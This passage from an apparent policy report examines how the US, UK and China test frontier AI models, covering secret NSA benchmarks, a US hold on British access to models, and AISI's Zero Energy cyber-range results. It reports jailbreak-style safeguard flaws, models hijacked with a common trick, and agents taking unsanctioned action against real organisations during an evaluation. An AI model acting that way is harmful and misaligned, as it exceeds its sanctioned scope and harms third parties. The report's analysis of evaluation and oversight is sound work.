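The government also has harsher tools. About a week after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called this federal ban "chaotic." The controls also covered Mythos, another Anthropic model. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it.

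CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, this work had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

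In this episode, CAISI may have measured the model's abilities well, and politicians ignored the measurement. That gives partners such as London or Brussels a reason not to copy an American decision to restrict or approve a model, but a much weaker reason to discard the test result, if CAISI will share it.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The agencies finished on time. On 3 August, a White House official said the details of the voluntary cyber tests were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

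The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It had still not released the document by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

This secrecy goes further than the executive order requires. Under the order, the benchmark is classified, but the framework is a set of arrangements between the government and companies. It presumably covers how developers give access, which protections apply and who receives the results. The White House could publish most of that without revealing any hacking tasks. Partner governments would then at least know whether the arrangements let American officials share results abroad, and on what terms.

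### The case for keeping tests secret

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the tests themselves. To test whether a model can help a novice past the point where amateur attempts to make a pathogen usually fail, testers first have to write down that point and the solution. The answer key is then a short guide for would-be attackers, and even the questions reveal where the difficulty lies. If the testers know this from intelligence about a particular group, the questions may also reveal how they obtained it. A leaked test also soon stops working, because its contents can end up in training data, and later models will then score well from memory.

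In a hacking test, the results can be more sensitive than the questions. If the NSA let a model attack a replica of an American military network and the model found three ways in, the test report would list three ways into the real network. Even the score alone could help an enemy, who would learn that a model anyone can rent is worth trying against that kind of target.

Defenders also need time to repair as many software flaws as possible before a model's release, because a model that can find flaws in widely used software will find them for anyone with access. The executive order gives agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of military and national-security systems. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Early access to the models gives defenders a head start. Each additional institute that holds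 the model or the list of flaws during this period is another place from which they could leak. The Congressional Research Service worries that even the American government's collection of model details and threat data will attract attackers.

Some critics of the recent secrecy accept much of this. In a June letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, but he also praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries could steal American technology (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

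The argument is convincing for weapons questions, answer keys and unpatched flaws, but not for headline findings like AISI's published figure on viral recovery protocols. The need for time to patch a flaw also ends once a patch is available.

Patching is an odd reason to exclude allies, because their hospitals and banks run much of the same software. If the NSA finds a flaw and warns only American operators, everyone else stays exposed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly known about for years and kept for its own hacking, until someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it, and hospitals across England were disrupted. British officials therefore have some reason to ask what the NSA will do with the flaws that AI models now find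 for it.

The United States can share classified test results with allies. The NSA and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, have shared secrets since the 1940s, and AISI's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to Transformer. Britain therefore has people and channels through which it could receive a classified result, and probably examine how the NSA got it, so national security mainly affects where Britain can discuss the results. The European Commission and most members of the Network don't have such close ties to the NSA.

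### Who checks the NSA?

The NSA director has a say in both the standard and how models are judged against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this makes the system less credible, because no outside experts can catch errors. For example, if the hacking tasks were out of date or the testers gave the model too few attempts, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and outsiders might not notice until after an attack.

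The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of the government's research centres as assessors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities, suitable staff and contracts with the department, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would require time and resources.

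This would be a sensible improvement, mostly for Americans. A research centre could catch a badly designed task, but it would be working for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A foreign government would therefore get a second American opinion, which would help somewhat if it worried about incompetence but not much if it worried that American interests shape the result.

The federation's other proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This may be more useful abroad, because a foreign institute could then find out whether it could ever qualify and what it would have to do.

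The American security agencies are also customers for AI models. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that plans to use a model has good reason to look hard for its weaknesses, but less reason to tell other governments about them.

### CAISI stops publishing

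In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd's letter followed on 26 June. He thought open findings helped other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. By August, other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

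They had not resumed by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. By then the framework had been complete for three months, so either the original reason had expired or officials understood "putting the order into effect" very broadly. The reason never fitted biology well, because the benchmark in the order covers only hacking. NIST still publishes on methods, and its November draft on uplift studies shows how the American government thinks a novice trial should work, but outsiders can no longer read the results of the government's own tests.

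CAISI may still share results privately after its public reports end. It has a memorandum of understanding with Britain's AISI on research and testing, and AISI may still receive more than the public does. The loss is greater for governments without such a relationship, and for the AI Office's scientific panel, which must give facts and reasons when it raises an alert.

### A move towards the White House

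CAISI's staff have also moved closer to the president's advisers. Officials recently asked them to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage CAISI about six months before. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

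Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that CAISI will gain prominence, and perhaps money, if it is closer to the president. Both could happen. The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding, but one would now be hard to spot because CAISI publishes no reports to compare with the company's account or another institute's.

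Besides the change in reporting lines, CAISI has had a lot of leadership turnover. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and NIST's director has been filling in since.

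CAISI also has a small budget. According to the Associated Press, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, apparently because it adds half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI can spend over two years. Even by the higher figure, AISI has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times as many staff.

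CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, but there is little public evidence of what it has found. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may have reported its discoveries in private or in classified settings, so a partner government can't tell from these documents how much it found.

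### The task force and the outside auditors

Responsibility for testing may soon shift again. In early October the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A foreign institute that negotiates with CAISI this winter cannot be sure that CAISI will still be the right partner in the spring.

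The task force also oversees an accord that Trump signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), it had no deadlines until December, when the companies promised to hire an external auditor by the 31st. Microsoft did not sign the accord, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

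The auditors are a new kind of tester between the developer and the state. It is hard to predict how much they will add to the evidence. The companies have a date for hiring them, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the White House had not said by November how it would monitor the accord. An auditor hired by the developer also has a conflict of interest, which the federation's research centres would not have.

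The audits could still be awkward for the American government. If officials accept the findings of a private firm that OpenAI pays, they will find it hard to explain to allies why they cannot accept a test by AISI. They could reply that the auditors check a company's internal controls rather than measure what its models can do, which would be a fair answer if it turns out to be true.

### What a partner can do with an American result

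If the NSA told an allied government that a new model fell below its threshold, that result alone would be almost useless to the ally, which would not know the tasks, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities or where the threshold lies. The model might be unable to get into a Pentagon network and still be quite good at breaking into a Portuguese hospital's network.

An NSA warning that a model is dangerous is more useful to a partner than an assurance that it is safe. A mistaken warning wastes one of the partner's tests, while a mistaken assurance may get people hurt. So a partner can reasonably use an American warning to decide what to test first, even when it cannot check the evidence, but it should ask for much more before it accepts an American assurance in place of a test.

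A US warning about an American product would normally be especially credible because it goes against the country's commercial interest. That is less certain at present because the administration has been openly hostile to Anthropic. A warning about an Anthropic model could reflect that hostility, just as a warning about a Chinese model could help American companies sell theirs. A partner government would have to know which office wrote the finding and whether anyone in the White House changed it.

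The benchmark's secrecy is probably the easier problem to solve. The NSA could let a few cleared British testers read the tasks and repeat some of the scoring. For governments without that access, American testers could prepare public tasks and show that models that do well on the secret tasks also do well on the public ones. A partner could then run the public tasks on ten models, compare its ranking with the American one, and decide whether to trust the American result for an eleventh. This would not work for every threat. A developer could also train its model on the public tasks, so the testers would have to keep replacing them.

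For sharing results, biology would be a better place to start than hacking. A novice trial does not expose American networks, the executive order does not classify it, and a partner could check the design and raw counts without seeing the most dangerous questions. With the developer's consent, CAISI could send the design and counts for one model to AISI or the AI Office. It would also need the White House's permission, or at least confidence that nobody there would object.

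## The United Kingdom: voluntary access and the 17-day American hold

The United Kingdom has a large and well-regarded testing institute, AISI, but no legal right to the models that AISI tests. The developers are mostly American and provide them voluntarily, so British testing also depends on the American government, which objected in September 2026.

### AISI's remit and powers

AISI is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies what frontier models can do and tries to identify risks before they reach the public. It cannot impose decisions on companies or other parts of government, as CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, pointed out in the summer of 2026. It also cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this power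 would require legislation. For now, AISI relies on agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Money is less of a problem for AISI. Stan reports that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Comparisons of AISI and CAISI in the American press imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

AISI also has close ties to the security services. Its main partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC helps AISI design its hacking tests. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint advice from the two organisations on using AI for defence. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust", citing Britain's place in the Five Eyes, the intelligence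 alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A few weeks later, the White House asked companies to withhold their models from AISI.

### The flaws in GPT-5

CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found over a dozen vulnerabilities that could have let someone make a biological weapon, and that OpenAI fixed them all in time for the release. A vulnerability here is a way round the safeguards, such as a prompt that gets the model to answer a question it should refuse. CEPA's account is probably generous, because getting such answers is only one step towards a weapon and OpenAI could fix only the flaws that somebody had found.

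Even so, because of this test, the flaws were gone before anyone could exploit them. Britain could not have got that protection by reading a partner's report after the release, although countries that had tested nothing benefited just as much.

A partner government would also need very little trust to rely on this kind of finding. If AISI sent CAISI its list of prompts, CAISI could try them on the released model in an afternoon and see whether any still worked.

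AISI couldn't guarantee that no flaws remained. Teams that attack the same safeguards often find different flaws, whereas repeating the novice trial should give roughly the same answer. A second government therefore has more reason to attack the safeguards again than to repeat the trial, and it would do this best with AISI's list, so that it didn't spend time finding the same dozen flaws.

### Zero Energy: the design and the result

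AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The range represented a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI had built in a route for the attacker to find. According to CEPA, AISI was the only non-American body with access to the model, and it published its evaluation within a week.

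AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The work took five months. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later told Sky News that nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027.

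AISI ran three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished (an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth), with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Many headlines gave the figures for its best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

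AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models got into the network. They approached it as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out most of the result's limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials, so in effect AISI tested what a model can do once it has some access to a network. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around the network.

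The findings may also understate the models' abilities, and AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

This result is unusually easy for a foreign government to use. AISI published the number of runs, the failures, the costs and its own mistake, far more than the odds ratio it gave for its viral recovery study. The network also isn't specific to Britain, so a Portuguese official who wanted to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a modestly defended company network would learn little more from testing it on a Portuguese copy of Zero Energy. The result doesn't cover other companies' models, which AISI has yet to test on the range, or how well the public version's safeguards hold.

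Constantin dates AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk scale, and AISI's results support that rating. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who want broader access. OpenAI also had its own tests, so it is unclear how much of this was due to AISI's findings.

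### What the NCSC told British organisations

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December, the same day as AISI's report. It addresses organisations in general, and its advice is mostly familiar. They should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be online, and retire old ones that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until they do, they should assume an attacker may already be inside. They should patch whatever stays online "within hours (rather than days)", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports.

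The NCSC warned against reading the test result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's own security standards, though defenders would probably be able to detect the attack. It also told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

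The timetable may be the most useful part. AISI compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The NCSC estimated that open-weight models are four to six months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and it expects them to reach the Zero Energy level during 2027. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so British organisations have until then to prepare.

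If Britain had relied on American testing, the NSA might well have told GCHQ in private what GPT-6.2 Astra could do. But a small manufacturer in Leeds isn't cleared to read a classified score, so the NCSC would have had to ask for expensive changes without showing the evidence. Because AISI ran the test and the NCSC had reviewed the network's design, the NCSC could explain in public what had happened and how far to trust the result. That is a good reason for Britain to want a test it can publish. An American test would have served just as well if CAISI had published it in similar detail, but CAISI had paused its public reports in June.

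### The hold, by date

In June, before the September hold, the US government had already used export controls to keep Anthropic's newest models from foreigners. Bloomberg described this as a block on release to any foreign national. Taken literally, that would include AISI's British staff, but it is unclear whether AISI lost access then.

In September, Anthropic announced another model, Mythos 5.1, and did not give it to AISI. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

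On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test these models either, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted one. AISI could presumably still use the publicly sold versions, but those have their safeguards on.

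On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes (as relayed in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

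The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The hold probably lasted longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1.

### What officials confirmed

Very little of this is on the record apart from Anthropic's announcement that it had restricted Mythos 5.1 and de Zoete's acknowledgement. The White House request is well supported, but by three anonymous sources. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Politico's two sources as a senior US administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The third is the British official who spoke to Bloomberg. Politico also traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, but Bloomberg's confirmation may not have covered that detail.

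The evidence linking the request to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Later articles, including Butcher's, state that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. That is plausible, but nobody has published the date of the request, and Anthropic could have decided on its own or in earlier talks with officials. Butcher also writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while most accounts use "asked". Anthropic had faced export controls three months earlier, so it may have seen little difference between the two.

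The Telegraph was at first the only source for the reversal. The Straits Times noted that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it. AISI's November test is better evidence, because AISI could not have run it without OpenAI's help. The test shows that OpenAI resumed sharing, but not that Anthropic did.

### The American argument

The senior administration official gave Politico two justifications. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and the official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Trump has made a broader version of the second point. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* that he said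 "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

The argument for a short head start to patch systems is much better than the argument from the companies' nationality. A head start concerns the order in which people see a model, while nationality, if it justifies anything, gives Washington a right to decide who else may test at all. The four questions for judging an objection distinguish the two arguments fairly well.

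The concern behind securing American systems is that the model could leak before defenders have patched the flaws it can find. It is debatable how much AISI would add to that risk. Testers often use a model on the developer's own computers, so no copy leaves the company. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. He isn't neutral, but if he is right, AISI is not the easiest place to steal a model.

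The testing itself is risky, which would have been a stronger argument for the Americans, although they don't seem to have used it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. Its *Incident Report* discloses that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations. Each extra institute that runs such tests is another place where this can happen. It would be fair to ask AISI for better containment before it receives the next model, and just as fair to ask it of American testers and of OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

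The claim that the companies are American names neither a duty nor a harm.

The White House may not have applied its objection to everyone. While AISI waited, Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, any of which could have leaked it. The White House could reasonably reply that these organisations needed a head start with Mythos 5.1 to find their own weak points. That reply doesn't work for the models that went on sale on 22 September, if the request covered them, because by then attackers could use them too. AISI would still differ from other users in having access to versions without safeguards, which might justify some delay but needs a separate argument.

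The statement that this had always been the policy is also hard to interpret. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, and American agencies may have tested it first then too, but quickly. If so, Britain had accepted testing second for some time, and the dispute in September was really about how long it had to wait.

A head start should also end at some point, whereas the companies' nationality would have remained a reason for the hold indefinitely. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days of early access, so a partner could reasonably expect to wait about that long. But the September request reportedly ran until "US review", with no public deadline. It ended after a British minister lobbied against it, and the White House did not announce that American systems were now secure. They may have been, but from the outside it looks more as if the hold ended because it had become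 a diplomatic nuisance.

Finally, the reported request covered new models as a whole, but a concern about hacking is a reason to delay only hacking tests, not to stop AISI from checking whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. The GPT-5 case suggests that Americans would have been safer if AISI had done that check.

So the White House could defend asking for a few weeks' priority on the models most capable of hacking, but it asked for considerably more.

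### The British reply

Britain argued little of its case in public during the hold and seems to have lobbied mostly in private. Ministers and AISI have made its position clear enough at other times. AISI exists to find risks before they reach the public, which it can't do if it gets the models afterwards. Narayan argued in December that "the science of defence has to move quicker than the science of offence".

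That harm is realistic. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP story, reports that AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted a British government department, the Canadian government and the European Commission. For British networks to be ready for a model on the day of its release, somebody has to tell the NCSC beforehand what the model can do.

But AISI did not have to do the testing itself. An American report with the methods, the main results and a list of the flaws would have met much of the need. Britain does not appear to have offered to accept one in place of early access, understandably, given how little CAISI was publishing. Still, a government that objects to being shut out should be able to say what it would accept instead. A good offer, and one hard to refuse, would have been to wait three weeks in return for being told within two days about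 any flaw in software that British hospitals use.

Britain treats other outside evidence more consistently. AISI compared its Zero Energy results with OpenAI's "Critical" rating and said the results supported that rating, so AISI takes a developer's assessment seriously.

Part of Britain's interest in doing its own testing is institutional, because AISI's reputation, ability to hire and influence abroad all come partly from seeing models before anyone else outside the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri discuss the loss of access as a threat to AISI's "relevance and impact", alongside growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. An institute worried about its relevance will tend to believe that its own test is indispensable. AISI had good evidence for this belief when it tested the safeguards on GPT-5, but the case is weaker for a measurement that CAISI could have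 made equally well.

### What Britain could lose, and when

A common objection to relying on a partner's test results is that the partner may stop supplying them, and the hold is the best available evidence for it. Before September, an advocate of reliance could have answered that close allies rarely cut each other off. CEPA observes that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments.

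They may rarely withhold results, but when they do so matters more than how often. Governments don't withhold at random. The United States has most reason to delay the results for the model that is best at hacking, because its own defenders most want to see that model first. If it sent Britain results for 19 models out of 20 and held back that one, Britain would have good information about 19 fairly harmless models and none about the one that threatened its hospitals. The 95% record would then be close to useless in an emergency, whereas Britain would lose little if the missing model were a random one, dropped because an official was on leave or a form went missing.

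Britain had not relied on American tests, but it still depended on others for access to the models. It had spent heavily on its own testers, computers and cyber ranges, and in September none of these helped with Mythos 5.1 because AISI didn't have the model. A national institute protects a country against a partner that tests badly or withholds its results, but not against one that can block access to the model. The same limit would apply to governments that cite the hold as a reason to build their own institutes, since a new institute in Ottawa or Lisbon would depend on the same few American companies.

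Relying on Britain instead of the United States would not help much either. CEPA concludes that AISI is for now the best place for an independent review of a dangerous model, but a country that used AISI's results would have lost its information on Mythos 5.1 when AISI did.

Britain can fall back on testing open models. Once a company has published a model's weights, no government can easily take them back, and AISI can test the model without asking anyone. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Testing them therefore gives Britain a rough picture of what closed models could do several months earlier. It can't show whether a particular American model's safeguards work, and several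 months is a long delay when a model can go from failing a cyber range to solving it every time between July and November.

The United States also depends on AISI. The companies get a skilled search for flaws at British expense, and American testers use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. If the hold kept AISI from testing a model, the model's American users also went without that search. This may be part of why the White House gave way, though nobody involved has said so.

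Britain would not have to repeat every American test. It could accept American results for most models and keep a team able to start work at a few days' notice if the results stopped coming. The team would need to test some models to maintain its skill, so this would cost more than relying entirely on American results, but much less than testing everything. The harder problem is guaranteeing that the team would get access to the model.

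### What Britain has considered since

One solution is to require access by law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and that November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding. Two years later, AISI still had no power to demand access to a model.

After the hold, Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, according to a Telegraph report cited by Butcher. The government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own departments and to give businesses more help from the NCSC. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan was due to argue that the companies must strengthen their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves.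 The amendments would help Britain learn about attacks sooner, but none of these measures would help AISI see a model before its release.

A legal power to demand models would probably not have helped much in September. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most reluctant companies would cooperate rather than lose their British customers. But a company under pressure from the White House could delay its British launch, and one under American export controls might have no lawful way to comply. Compulsion could also reduce what AISI receives. Companies now voluntarily give it versions without safeguards, but under a legal requirement they may provide only what the statute lists.

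Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. They would have it help build a British industry of private testers, which the national accreditation service could certify, and set requirements for domestic testing of AI in critical infrastructure. They also want it to do more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. These projects are sensible and Washington could not easily stop them, but the NCSC would not learn from them what the next Mythos can do before criminals get something similar.

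Burnham said on 30 November that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. He hopes for a global agreement. That would be difficult because the American president has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, although The Straits Times said the president's position might be shifting.

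A narrower agreement with Washington looks more achievable and would address the September problem. The United States could keep its head start up to a fixed limit, perhaps two or three weeks, after which companies would be free to give AISI the model. In the meantime, American testers would pass on urgent warnings, and AISI could begin the biology tests, which do not put American networks at risk. A president could still break the agreement, but would have to do so openly.

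## China's content tests and American tests of Chinese models

China and the United States often disagree about what makes a model dangerous, whereas Britain and the United States largely agree on that, even though they disagreed in September about who should see a model first. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had completed China's filing procedure for public AI services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Six months later, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, helped with most malicious requests once testers used a common trick, and repeated Chinese state narratives. Both governments may have measured correctly, since they were looking for different harms. Some answers that help a model pass China's tests count against it in American ones.

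### How a public AI service gets through China's procedure

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other regulators issued rules for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require a security assessment for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and its provider must file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, this covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, but not models that a company uses only internally.

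The provider first assesses its own model or hires an evaluator, then files through its local cyberspace office. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that the authorities then test the model themselves over several rounds. It quotes two scholars who disagree about how to describe the process. Angela Huyue Zhang describes many firms as merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration more like a licence. Sheehan's description seems to fit repeated official testing better.

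By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed filing, up from 346 fifteen months earlier. Another 598 applications had completed a lighter registration because they run directly on a model that has already been filed (both figures are from *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina). So China lets one test cover many products if the test is Chinese.

### The questions and the pass marks

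The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the details of the test. This national standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, along with China's computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek's 2025 filing came before the standard.

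The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The first group contains eight types of violations of "socialist core values," including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

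The standard's reference method uses three sets of questions:

- A general bank has at least 2,000 questions across all 31 types. Testers sample at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks. They do this once by hand and once with software.
- A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers sample at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
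- A third bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Testers again sample at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The third bank prevents a developer from passing with a model that avoids Chinese politics altogether. The assessors must update all three banks at least once a month, so the right answers can change with official policy.

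The 90% mark is an average over all 31 types, so a "pass" alone is hard for anyone else to use. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 for each type in the first two groups, so a sample of 1,000 might include only about 25 on a given type. A model could get all 25 wrong and still pass. A foreign government that cared only about the promotion of terrorism, for example, would need the score for that type.

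Some of the checks have little to do with politics. Assessors review records of where the training data came from and check that users can stop the company from training on what they type in four clicks or fewer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its companies compete fiercely.

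None of the 31 types mentions biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. A recipe for a pathogen might fall under terrorism or national security, but the assessor would only check whether the answer contained forbidden content. The assessor would not check whether the recipe works, which is what AISI and CAISI would most want to know.

### Chinese work on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

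Other Chinese bodies study these risks. In September 2025, two organisations under the CAC released version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses catastrophic risks. It isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought it could preview future standards. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The same month, the newsletter reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

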